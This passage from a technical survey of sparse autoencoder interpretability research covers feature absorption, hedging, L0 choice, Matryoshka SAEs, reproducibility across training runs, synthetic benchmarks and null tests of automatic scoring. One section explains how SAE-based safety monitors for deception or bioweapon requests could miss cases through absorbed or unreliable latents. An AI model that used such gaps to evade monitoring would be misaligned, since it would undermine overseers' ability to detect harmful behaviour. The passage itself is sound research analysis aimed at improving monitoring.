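The general latent often fires too weakly rather than staying fully silent. When the strength of the general feature varied, its latent fired alongside the specific one with a value of 0.22 where 1.00 was correct, and it stopped firing when the feature's strength fell to 0.75. Absorption also appeared, more weakly, when the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time. BatchTopK SAEs also showed absorption, although they have no penalty on the sum of latent values.

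### The absorption rate

Chanin and colleagues turned the "short" example into a measure that they could apply to hundreds of SAEs:

1. Find the latents that together detect a letter. A second latent counts if adding it to a k-sparse probe raises F1 by more than 0.03, so an uppercase and lowercase pair is not penalised.
2. Collect the words that the linear probe classifies correctly but on which none of these latents fires.
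3. Estimate how much the model's preference for the correct letter depends on each active latent. A word counts as absorbed if one latent matters far more than any other and its direction has some similarity to the probe's.
4. Divide the number of absorbed words by the number of words that the probe correctly assigned to the letter.

In Gemma Scope, wider SAEs and those with a lower L0 had higher absorption rates. Both follow from the derivation, since a wider dictionary has more specific latents that can take over cases, and a stricter limit on active latents makes using one fewer more valuable. Rates varied widely between letters but showed no clear pattern across layers. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including L1 and TopK SAEs they trained on Llama-3.2-1B, so choosing a better width or L0 can reduce absorption but is unlikely to remove it.

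The measure probably understates the problem, because it ignores general latents that fire too weakly and cases where several latents share the absorbed direction. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then attention has copied the first letter to a later token, so changing latents at the original word has little effect. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) describes the SAEBench version, which works at any layer because it measures how much each latent contributes along the probe's direction. Unlike the original, this version doesn't show that the model uses that contribution.

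Spelling is also an unusually favourable case for absorption, because every word has exactly one first letter and a wide dictionary has latents for many single words. There is some evidence of absorption in concepts based on meaning. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs of several sizes on a small model of children's stories. In the SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on female words such as "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In the SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent.

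### Feature hedging in narrow dictionaries

*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that using a narrower dictionary to reduce absorption produces the opposite fault, called feature hedging. When an SAE has too few latents to give every feature its own, a latent for one feature also picks up part of any other feature that tends to occur with it.

In the smallest example, one latent has to reconstruct two features, p and c. Suppose p occurs alone on 30% of tokens and together with c on 10%. A latent pointing along p reconstructs p perfectly but misses c, so its average squared error is 0.10. If the latent tilts 17 degrees towards c, its error on p alone rises from 0 to 0.08, but its error on p + c falls from 1 to 0.45, and the average drops to 0.07. The squared error is therefore lower for the mixture. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't help, because the mixed latent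 fires on the same tokens as the pure one.

Absorption comes from training the autoencoder to be sparse, whereas hedging comes from training it to reconstruct accurately. Hedging can also occur when two features are merely correlated, without one implying the other. If the correlation is negative, the latent for one feature includes a negative amount of the other, which has no latent of its own.

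To measure hedging in language models, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso added 64 latents to a trained SAE, then continued training it and an unchanged copy on the same text. If an old latent's decoder direction had contained part of a feature that now has its own latent, the direction should lose that part. They measured how far the old directions moved along the new ones and subtracted the movement along random directions. In Gemma-2-2B, hedging was much worse at widths of 4,096 and below. It fell as the SAEs got wider but had not reached zero at 65,536, the largest width they tried.

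In one case, the researchers added a single latent to an SAE with 8,192 latents, and the new latent came to fire on links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that changed most along the new one's direction was for "rel", an attribute that web pages use mainly for such links. Old latents could also change direction for other reasons, such as splitting, so the measure may somewhat overstate hedging. Even so, it suggests that no practical width avoids both faults.

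### What happens when L0 is wrong

An SAE can mix features even when it has enough latents for all of them. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) created artificial activations from 50 features, of which 11 were present on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned all the features exactly. With an L0 of 5, mixing affected every latent, and most latents contained parts of features correlated with their own. With an L0 of 18, the SAE also mixed features, but many of its latents were still correct.

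When L0 is too low, a wrong dictionary has a lower reconstruction error than the correct one. The trained SAE with an L0 of 5 had a squared error of 2.73, and a dictionary with the 50 true directions, restricted to the same L0, had an error of 4.88. The true dictionary had to drop most of the features present, while the trained SAE's mixed latents covered a little of each. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the error in this situation, so training that started from it would move away.

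Researchers usually compare SAE methods by plotting reconstruction error against L0 and preferring the method with the lower error at each L0. On the artificial data, researchers using this comparison would reject the correct dictionary at every L0 below 11.

The damage from too low an L0 is also hard to undo. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started training with L0 too low and then raised it, many latents stayed wrong, whereas the SAE still found the correct features when they started too high and lowered L0 to 11.

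Nobody knows the correct L0 for a real language model. But latents that contain parts of the same features have similar decoder directions, so the average absolute cosine similarity between the decoder directions of all pairs of latents can serve as a sign of mixing that needs no labels. On the artificial data, this average was lowest at the true L0. In SAEs with 32,768 latents for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and k-sparse probes on the latents worked best at about the same L0. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100.

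The evidence against a low L0 is stronger than the evidence for 200 specifically. For one Gemma layer, the curve was almost flat above 200, so it could rule out a low L0 but not identify the best one. At an L0 of 750, some latents seemed to become cleaner while others became more mixed, which suggests that no single setting suits every latent. JumpReLU SAEs, which give each latent its own threshold, degraded less at high L0 than BatchTopK SAEs did. In the first-letter test, the best single latents appeared at a lower L0, roughly 25 to 100. But that test used different SAEs and judged one latent at a time, while the probes at an L0 of 200 could combine several.

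### Matryoshka SAEs

Matryoshka SAEs are the best-tested remedy for absorption. Each of their nested dictionaries must reconstruct the activation by itself, so reconstruction error rises when a general latent fails to fire on an example of its concept.

In the earlier example, suppose the inner dictionary contains only the "starts with S" latent and the full dictionary adds the "short" latent. On the word "short", the full dictionary's loss is still 0.80 without the gap and 0.57 with it. The inner dictionary cannot represent c in either case. Without the gap, it still rebuilds p, so its error is 1 and its penalty is 0.4. With the gap, it rebuilds nothing, so its error is 2. The losses of the two dictionaries add up to 2.2 without the gap and 2.57 with it, so training now favours a general latent that fires on "short".

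Bussmann and colleagues tested a Matryoshka SAE on Gemma-2-2B with five nested dictionaries, ranging from 2,048 to 65,536 latents. At an L0 of 40, its absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE. It needed one latent per letter on average, while the BatchTopK SAE spread the information over three. On the children's stories, a Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue", as well as one that fired on female names without gaps.

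The drawbacks were fairly small. The Matryoshka SAE explained 70% of the variance instead of 72%, and training took about 50% longer. At higher L0 values, it raised the model's loss about as much as the BatchTopK SAE did. Absorption improves reconstruction at a given L0, so a method that prevents it should score slightly worse on reconstruction.

Matryoshka SAEs are prone to hedging because their inner dictionaries are narrow SAEs. In the example above, tilting the inner "starts with S" latent towards c could lower the error further. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso therefore describe Matryoshka SAEs as trading absorption for hedging. They propose balancing the two by giving the inner dictionaries less weight in the loss. Absorption puts a negative amount of the specific feature into the general latent's encoder and hedging puts in a positive amount, so the two can cancel. On artificial data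 with one general feature and three specific ones, a weight of 0.25 on the inner dictionary gave a nearly perfect result.

On Gemma-2-2B, the researchers tested a Matryoshka SAE with five levels, each given about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one. It beat both the ordinary Matryoshka SAE and the standard SAE on feature splitting, k-sparse probing, and a test of whether deleting one concept's latents leaves other concepts intact. Absorption also remained low. Heavier inner weights did better on a closely related test, which removes a misleading association from a classifier, and the researchers could not explain why. They also found that a single weight cannot always cancel both faults for every latent.

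Matryoshka training also leaves open whether the general latents are the right ones. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that nesting keeps the early latents general but does not guarantee that the same ones appear across training runs or at different values of L0.

### Latents that drop out when the wording changes

A latent can also miss a case because other latents narrowly outrank it. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, studied this in TopK SAEs. They measured a latent's sensitivity, the chance that it still fires when someone rewrites a text on which it fired without changing the meaning:

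$$S_i = \mathbb{E}_{x:\,A_i(x)=1}\; P\big(A_i(x') = 1\big)$$

Here $A_i(x)$ is 1 if latent i is active on text x, and x′ is a random paraphrase of x. They trained SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 with three widths and three values of k. Common latents, active on at least half of the sample, were very stable. Rare latents, active on between 0.5% and 5% of it, became less sensitive as k grew:

| Active latents (k) | Sensitivity of rare latents | Texts with a near-tie at the cutoff |
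|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.645 | 10% |
| 64 | 0.591 | 27% |
| 128 | 0.497 | 54% |

Width made little difference, with averages within two percentage points of one another. Reconstruction error, the usual score, improved as k grew, but reliability fell.

The last column suggests the cause. It gives the share of texts on which the k-th and next latents had almost the same score, so a small change could swap them. In one example with k = 128, a rare latent ranked 128th on the original sentence but 155th on a paraphrase with the same content, so it dropped out. Among the active latents closest to the cutoff, 94% dropped out on the paraphrase, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it.

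Huang and colleagues then added a training term that, when a latent is active on a text, keeps it ranked above its nearest competitors on a paraphrase of that text. On texts not used to design the method, the sensitivity of rare latents rose from 0.467 to 0.555, with almost no change in reconstruction error. The method gained 1.7 points on a Qwen model, where sensitivity was already above 0.9, but lost 0.8 points on Gemma-2-9B, so it doesn't help every model. Simply forcing a wider gap at the cutoff quadrupled the reconstruction error and lowered sensitivity.

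These figures probably exaggerate how often latents fail to fire in ordinary use. Huang and colleagues trained the SAEs on single tokens but measured sensitivity on the average activation of a whole text. That average mixes the features of many tokens, so more latents compete for the same k places. Some rare latents may also respond to a particular wording, and these should stop firing when the wording changes.

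This result seems to conflict with the advice to raise L0. Raising it reduces absorption and hedging, but in these SAEs it made rare latents less reliable. Both findings may hold if the correct L0 for this layer of GPT-2 is well below 128, because the extra active latents would then have little support in the activation. No one has measured absorption, hedging and the reliability of rare latents on the same SAEs.

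### What a safety monitor would miss

People usually interpret a latent by reading the texts on which it fires most strongly. Those texts can show that the latent is precise but not which cases it misses, so the "starts with S" latent would easily pass this inspection. Chanin and colleagues note that most earlier work on latents relied on such examples, and that even the more careful studies mostly measured only precision.

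Suppose an auditor finds a latent whose top examples are all deceptive messages and sets an alarm on it. If the SAE also has a latent for fake invoices, that latent may have absorbed the "deception" direction, in which case fake invoices would not trigger the alarm. The model would still represent the invoices as deceptive and could act on that, just as Gemma still identified "short" as starting with S. The auditor could see the invoice latent fire, but would have to know in advance to monitor it. Monitoring more latents helps only if someone can identify the right ones, and Chanin and colleagues warn that the number needed may be much larger than expected.

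The only dependable way to find such gaps is to compare the latent with labelled examples, as the first-letter test did. Labels for spelling take almost no effort to produce, but labelling deception takes a lot of work, and the examples would still omit any kinds of deception that nobody thought to include. Someone who has good labels could also train a linear probe on them directly. The need for labels weakens the case for enumerative safety in particular, because the list of features was supposed to reveal dangers that nobody had thought to test for.

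Unreliable latents are harder to detect when they rarely fire. Huang and colleagues excluded from their averages any latent active on less than 0.5% of the sample, because it fired too seldom for a stable estimate. A latent for requests about biological weapons would probably fall in that group, so even a measure designed to catch unreliable latents would not show whether it is reliable.

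## Do sparse autoencoders find the same features each time, and the right ones when these are known?

If a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds a model's features, training it again should give the same ones. Consistent features could still be wrong, because every run could make the same mistake. Researchers test consistency by training several SAEs that differ only in their random starting values. They test correctness on artificial activations built from features they chose.

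### Matching the latents of two runs

The latents of an SAE have no fixed order, so latent 5 in one run may correspond to latent 9,000 in another. To compare two runs, researchers match latents by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions. The simplest rule is to match each latent with the most similar one in the other SAE. A stricter rule is to pair the latents one to one, using the Hungarian algorithm to find the pairing with the highest total similarity.

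Suppose latent A1 has a similarity of 0.95 with B1 and 0.1 with B2, while A2 has 0.75 with B1 and 0.2 with B2. The simple rule matches both A1 and A2 to B1, with similarities above the usual threshold of 0.7. The one-to-one rule pairs A1 with B1 and A2 with B2, because 0.95 + 0.2 is more than 0.1 + 0.75, so only A1 has a match above the threshold. On real SAEs the two rules nearly always agree.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired latents one-to-one and compared encoder directions as well as decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared only if both comparisons matched it to the same counterpart, each with a similarity of at least 0.7. They trained two TopK SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on the output of one MLP layer in Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. The two SAEs shared only 42%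 of their latents. For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on an MLP layer in Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

The similarities fell into two groups, so most latents had either a close counterpart or none. The share of latents without a counterpart fell slowly as more SAEs were trained. With nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in any one SAE appeared in none of the other eight, and the best-fitting curve for this share levelled off above zero.

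Many of the latents without a counterpart were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1 for predicting when it fired. Its nearest match in the other SAE had a similarity of about 0.1 and fired on short strings inside longer words. A single run therefore misses concepts that another run finds, and a good description of a latent doesn't indicate that another run will find it.

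These figures are much lower than the 94% that Leask and colleagues found for SAEs of equal size on GPT-2. Paulo and Belrose point out that earlier studies used smaller dictionaries and the L1 penalty, both of which increased the overlap in their own tests. The overlap also rose with longer training and fell when they allowed more active latents. They conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up the activations, but not a universal list of the features the model uses.

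### What the unstable latents do

Comparing two runs cannot show whether a latent missing from one of them would reappear in most other runs or in almost none. For *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, of which 64 were active per token. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a latent with a decoder similarity of at least 0.7. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%.

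About 52% of the latents were stable and 10% were unstable. On average, a latent had about a 75% chance of reappearing. This is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but the test was easier because it ignored the encoder, and the dictionaries were smaller.

The unstable latents mattered less to the model's performance. They fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. To make up for this difference, Gerasimov and colleagues set four times as many unstable latents as stable ones to zero, choosing both groups at random. Removing the unstable group still hardly changed the explained variance or the model's loss, while removing the stable group did much more damage. The unstable latents also tended to respond to spelling or punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic descriptions and in 11% of those for stable latents.

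This result and Delisle and Tan's seemingly opposite one for GPT-2 can both hold, because Delisle and Tan examined only the 50 most important latents, whereas Gerasimov and colleagues sampled latents at random. Together, the results mean that a latent's importance can't be used as a measure of its reproducibility, or vice versa.

Gerasimov and colleagues then asked whether the unstable latents were noise. The directions of the unstable latents had an effective rank (a measure of how many dimensions a set of directions fills) of about 60% of the full activation space, compared with about 80% for the stable latents. The individual unstable latents changed between runs, but the region they covered stayed much the same, since its main directions in one run also described the unstable latents of other runs well.

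This can happen in a plane, for example. Three directions spaced 120 degrees apart, like those in the first worked example, can rebuild any point in the plane from positive amounts of two of them, and so can the same three directions rotated by any angle. If a model uses the whole plane, all rotations reconstruct it about equally well, so the SAE's starting values determine which one it learns.

To test this explanation, Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial 32-dimensional activations from 100 features. Eighty pointed in unrelated directions and 20 lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

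The explanation is plausible, but the case of GPT-2 is much less clear-cut than the artificial one. A region that fills 60% of GPT-2's activation space still has several hundred dimensions, so we can know the region and still know little about which concepts it holds. Gerasimov and colleagues say they have not shown that every unstable latent arises this way. Even if they all do, a person reading one dictionary still sees latents that another run would replace.

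They also built a more reproducible SAE by pooling latents from several runs, removing near-duplicates and keeping those most likely to reappear. After brief further training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE. But that training made some latents less reproducible again, which suggests that unstable directions help reconstruction a little.

### The same directions with different active latents

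Matching decoder directions compares the dictionaries of SAEs but not their codes, meaning which latents are active on each token and their values. Anyone who monitors a latent relies on the code. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that two SAEs can have exactly the same dictionary and equally good reconstructions but different codes.

Two TopK SAEs with the same dictionary could use completely different latents for the same token. For example, if the dictionary has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), and up to two latents may be active, the activation (1, 0) can be written as the first direction with a value of 1, or as the sum of the third and fourth directions, each with a value of 0.71. Both codes reconstruct the activation perfectly.

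A condition from the mathematics of sparse signals, the restricted isometry property, rules this out. It requires that for any code $z$ with few non-zero entries,

$$(1-\delta)\|z\|^2 \le \|Dz\|^2 \le (1+\delta)\|z\|^2$$

where $D$ is the matrix of decoder directions and $\delta$ is small. The example violates it because the difference between the two codes, (1, 0, −0.71, −0.71), is clearly not zero, but the decoder turns it into zero. Nobody can check the condition for every combination of latents in a large dictionary. Nelson and colleagues therefore require it only for combinations that occur in the data. If two SAEs meet this weaker condition, reconstruct accurately, and see latents in enough different combinations, their dictionaries and codes must nearly agree, and the disagreement shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does.

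They measured agreement between codes as the number of latents active in both SAEs divided by the number active in either. They then made three cumulative changes to a TopK SAE. The first allowed latents to take negative values, the second penalised dictionaries that violate the condition, and the third replaced the single-step encoder with one that refines its output five times. They tested each version on artificial data, made from 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, and on Pythia-160M.

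| Version | Error, artificial | Code overlap, artificial | Error, Pythia | Code overlap, Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.447 | 0.11 | 0.166 | 0.40 |
| Negative values allowed | 0.318 | 0.49 | 0.177 | 0.63 |
| Penalty added | 0.318 | 0.49 | 0.179 | 0.53 |
| Five-step encoder added | 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.148 | 0.38 |

On the artificial data, the full method made the runs agree almost perfectly. The comparison favours it somewhat, because features in this data could have negative strengths, which an ordinary TopK latent cannot represent. On Pythia-160M, allowing negative values helped most, and the version with the lowest error had the least agreement between runs.

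In the TopK results for Pythia, the matched decoder directions of the two SAEs had an average similarity of 0.81, which most studies would report as a fairly stable dictionary. But their active latents had an overlap of 0.40, which means that only about 23 of the 40 latents active per token were the same. Figures for shared directions therefore overstate how similar two runs' active latents are on a particular text.

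### Whether training or the objective is to blame

Runs could disagree for two reasons. The training objective may have several equally good solutions, so even perfect training might not find the same one each time. Or it may have a single best solution that training fails to reach. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that SAEs trained on different amounts of data will converge on the same latents under conditions that rule out both problems, but their theorem doesn't show whether real SAEs meet those conditions.

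Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between runs to the SAE's non-convex loss, which has many low points, so a run ends in whichever one its starting values lead to. Too little training data also contributes. Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs on activations from 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with one trained on 500 million, using Paulo and Belrose's strict test. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B, the share of matching latents rose from 2% to 17% and then 29%. Its reconstructions were close to those of the 500-million-token SAE long before that, so a good reconstruction score doesn't show that the latents have settled.

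Those percentages may overstate how often separately trained SAEs find the same features. In two of the three example pairs of matched latents that Ghosh and colleagues print, the latents have the same position in both dictionaries. This would be very unlikely if the SAEs had started from different random values, so they probably started from the same ones. The percentages also don't measure how well two runs on 500 million tokens would agree, because the larger run is only a reference.

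More training does not fix the problem completely. Gerasimov and colleagues trained their TopK SAEs on up to 10 billion tokens, and the unstable share levelled off at about 8%. Changing the objective had a much larger effect, as their comparison of SAE types on the same layer of GPT-2 shows:

| SAE type | Active latents (L0) | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
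| L1 | 91 | 85.6% | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

Unstable latents almost disappear with the L1 penalty, which fits what Delisle and Tan saw when they added such a penalty to TopK training, but reconstruction is worse at the same L0. JumpReLU has the same explained variance as TopK and a third as many unstable latents, though it uses more active latents.

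The objective therefore looks like the larger cause for TopK SAEs, and imperfect training adds to it. Nelson and colleagues, however, conclude that optimisation is the main remaining obstacle for their own method, because the five-step encoder gave the lowest error on Pythia but poor agreement. Their theorem does not settle this, since it guarantees agreement only when the error is small, and the error on Pythia was about 150 times as large as on the artificial data.

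A more reproducible SAE is not necessarily more accurate. Absorption and combined latents such as "blue square" lower the L1 penalty, so different runs may well produce the same errors. Agreement between runs is a minimum requirement, and testing anything beyond it requires data with known features.

### Artificial features that the SAE should recover

Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on synthetic activations whose true features were known. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, which crowded the directions together and made them harder to recover. They made each activation by adding up about 20 of these directions, with strengths that varied moderately around 1. Each SAE had 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20 to match the data, though a researcher working on a real model would not know either number. They measured recovery by the cosine similarity between each true direction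 and the nearest decoder direction.

In the first version of the data, where every feature was equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. Only 3 of the 3,200 features had a BatchTopK latent with a similarity above 0.8.

The second version was closer to real text, with some features appearing on one activation in 16 and others on one in 300,000. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them the most common ones.

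SAEs miss rare features because these contribute little to the squared error. Korznikov and colleagues spread the feature frequencies evenly on a logarithmic scale, so the rarest half of the features, 1,600 in all, makes up only about 0.7% of appearances. An SAE could ignore that half and lose less than 1% of the variance. The most common 8% of features make up about 55% of appearances, and the most common 43% make up nearly 99%. A latent that helps reconstruct several common features at once therefore lowers the loss more than one that represents a rare feature correctly.

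These artificial activations contain no noise, so the true features at their true strengths would explain all of the variance. The explained variance of 71% was therefore far from the best possible. Nobody could have known that on a real model, where 71% would seem respectable, given that Templeton and colleagues reported 65% for Claude 3 Sonnet.

The setting is unusually hard because it has 3,200 random directions in only 100 dimensions. A typical direction has a cosine similarity of about 0.35 with its closest neighbour, so an SAE has many ways to get a roughly correct sum from the wrong directions. Real models may be less crowded. The result also depends heavily on the type of SAE. TopK recovered nearly every feature here and BatchTopK nearly none, although the two behaved almost identically on GPT-2 in the table above. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on each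 activation leaves less room for alternative solutions. That may be right, but the gap is so large that the 7–9% figure is weak evidence about how many features a BatchTopK SAE finds in a language model. The link between rarity and loss is more likely to carry over, because it follows from the squared error itself.

### SynthSAEBench

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a larger and more realistic artificial test that other researchers can reuse. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. The closest neighbour of a typical feature has a similarity of about 0.15, and they estimate that a model the size of Gemma-2-2B would be equally crowded if it held a billion features. The program makes an activation in four steps:

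1. It decides which features are present, using a fixed frequency for each and a pattern of correlations between them. The base frequencies run from 40% down to 0.05%.
2. It applies a hierarchy. Most of the features (10,880) belong to 128 family trees, in which a specific feature can appear only if its parent does, and only one child of the same parent can appear at a time.
3. It gives each remaining feature a random strength, and scales a child's strength by its parent's.
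4. It multiplies each direction by its strength and adds the results together with a constant.

About 34 features are present on average. The recommended SAE has only 4,096 latents, because real dictionaries probably also have fewer latents than the model has features. The program records which features were present, so researchers can score each latent as a detector for the feature its direction most resembles. The average F1 score ignores features that have no latent, so even an SAE with a perfect score would lack latents for at least three quarters of the features.

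No SAE came close to a perfect score. Matryoshka SAEs had the highest F1, about 0.88, although they reconstructed the activations poorly. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs scored about the same as each other, as they tend to on language models. Raising L0 made latents miss their features less often but fire more often when those features were absent. Chanin and colleagues saw the same pattern in the first-letter test. Linear probes trained with the true labels reached an average F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contained the information needed to detect them.

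In SynthSAEBench every feature is a direction, and the SAEs still make mistakes. This weakens a common defence of SAEs, that they do badly on language models because real features are not simple directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the SAEs and their training are to blame, and that an SAE that fails here is unlikely to work on a real model. Some of the mistakes come from the choice of width, though, because a dictionary with a quarter as many latents as features will hedge, as narrow SAEs do elsewhere. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard that as part of the problem to solve. An SAE that did well on the benchmark might still fail on structures in real models that the benchmark leaves out.

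The artificial data can also show whether a benchmark ranks good SAEs above bad ones, and *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes such an audit.

### A fixed encoder or a search for each activation

In the worked example with two features, the SAE's one-step encoder gave (1.5, 0, 0) when the true code was (2, 1, 0). The older method, sparse coding, treats each activation $x$ as a separate problem and searches for the code that minimises

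$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|x - Dz\|^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$$

One common algorithm, FISTA, starts with all latents at zero. It repeatedly adjusts the code to reduce the error and shrinks small values to zero, until the code stops changing. On the worked example, this search would find the second feature, because once it has reduced the first latent's error, its later steps reduce the error that remains.

An SAE avoids this search by using an encoder, trained on many activations, to approximate its result in one step. Statisticians call this amortisation, and the resulting loss of accuracy is the amortisation gap. The gap should be widest on combinations of features absent from the training data, because the encoder has learned which features usually occur together, while the search uses only the activation and the dictionary.

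In theory, a search should do better than a purely linear method when features overlap. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model with a million features, 100 of them active at once. Leaving out constant factors, a search needs about 920 dimensions to recover the active features. A linear method needs about 20,000, which is more than the 4,096 dimensions of a typical transformer.

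One experiment used artificial data with up to 10,000 features and held back some combinations for the test. In the simplest case, the training data contains features 1 and 2 together and features 2 and 3 together, but never 1 and 3. Searching with the true dictionary worked almost perfectly at every size. A classifier trained on the resulting codes to tell whether feature 1 was strong was right about 97% of the time on the new combinations. The activations therefore held enough information to do this, but the SAEs did much worse.

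This could be due to the encoder or the dictionary. To test this, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept each trained SAE's dictionary and replaced its encoder with a full search. Recovery hardly improved, even when the search started from the SAE's own code. Many of the decoder directions were wrong, and no search can find the right features in a dictionary that lacks them. They conclude that the dictionary is the main problem, although the encoder is also imperfect.

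Traditional dictionary learning, which alternates between searching for codes and correcting the directions, did better than SAEs on small problems. With 100 features and 1,000 training examples, its codes had a correlation of about 0.98 with the true ones, and SAEs did not reach that level even with more data. But with 5,000 features it also failed, and its directions had a similarity of only about 0.25 with the true ones. Nobody has yet shown that it can learn a correct dictionary of the size a language model would need.

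In Nelson and colleagues' experiments on artificial data, the differences between runs seem to come from the encoder instead. The SAEs that allowed negative values learned similar dictionaries in every run. These dictionaries were good enough for a full search to produce codes with an overlap of 0.91 between runs, but the SAEs' own encoders produced codes with an overlap of only 0.49.

The two findings are compatible because training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary together. When Nelson and colleagues gave their SAE the five-step encoder, the dictionary also improved, and its average similarity between runs rose from 0.93 to 0.999. A weak encoder can thus make training produce a wrong dictionary, and replacing the encoder afterwards does not correct it. This would also explain why Engels and colleagues gained so little when they applied a better search to finished SAEs for Gemma.

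However, using a stronger encoder during training doesn't reliably solve the problem. SynthSAEBench includes matching pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract what each one explains before choosing the next. They had the best reconstructions of the five types tested, but their latents matched the true features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the same features into fewer dimensions, the explained variance of these SAEs went up while their latents got worse. The encoder was using accidental overlaps between features to lower the error, much as Bricken and colleagues had feared when they chose a simple encoder.

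On real activations, a full search has helped only a little so far. Barin-Pacela and colleagues used the traditional method to learn a dictionary of 16,384 directions for Gemma-2-2B, then trained classifiers on its codes for eight text-classification tasks. On all eight tasks, these classifiers were more accurate than ones trained on a TopK SAE's codes, by an average of 1.2 percentage points. A search should help most with new combinations of concepts, but the tasks did not test these because no public benchmark for language models holds out known combinations from training.

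## Do the standard scores tell learned features from chance?

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so researchers can't compare latents with them directly, as they can with artificial data. They rely mostly on indirect scores, and take a high score as a sign that the SAE has found something the model learned. That inference holds only if the score drops when the model or the SAE has learned nothing. Researchers can check this by computing the same score for a language model with random weights or an SAE with random directions, a comparison statisticians call a null model.

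### How automatic interpretability scoring works

The simulation method that Cunningham and colleagues used needs a predicted value for every token, which takes a lot of computation for a dictionary with thousands or millions of latents. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) describes tests that use the same kind of description but need less computation because they require only yes-or-no judgments. A language model is given the description and a mixture of new examples and picks out the ones that match. The score depends on how well its choices agree with the latent's actual activations.

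In the version called detection, the language model reads whole texts and picks the ones that activate the latent somewhere. In fuzzing, some tokens in each example are marked, and the language model judges whether those are the tokens that activate the latent. Latents are zero on most tokens, so simulation mostly measures whether the description picks out the non-zero ones. Fuzzing tests almost the same thing, and its scores agree best with those from simulation.

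The two tests can give different results. Suppose a latent, like some that Bricken and colleagues found, fires on "the" in texts about physics, and its description is just "the word 'the'". The description will do well at fuzzing, because it is enough to tell right marks from wrong ones, but badly at detection, because nearly every English text contains "the".

*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) compares these scores with a test that needs no description. A person sees several texts, all but one of which activate the latent, and picks the odd one out. Across 56 latents, people's accuracy correlated at 0.69 with the fuzzing score and 0.50 with the detection score. The scores therefore measure whether the texts that activate a latent have something in common that people can recognise. But a simple word search for "papers" would also find texts with something recognisable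 in common. The texts that activated a latent most strongly were also the easiest to recognise, so a description based only on those covers the latent where it is easiest to interpret.

### Language models with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran the null test on the Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the residual stream of five versions of each model:

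- the trained model
- a model in which random numbers, with the same mean and variance as the trained weights, replace every weight, including the embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input)
- the same kind of random model, but with the trained embeddings kept
- the model at step 0, as its developers set it up before any training
- a control, in which the trained model receives a fresh random vector for every token, so that the same word gets a different vector each time it appears

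The SAEs used TopK, with 32 active latents and 64 latents per activation dimension. Heap and colleagues picked 100 latents at random from each SAE, had Llama 3.1 70B write and test descriptions of them, and scored its answers by AUROC.

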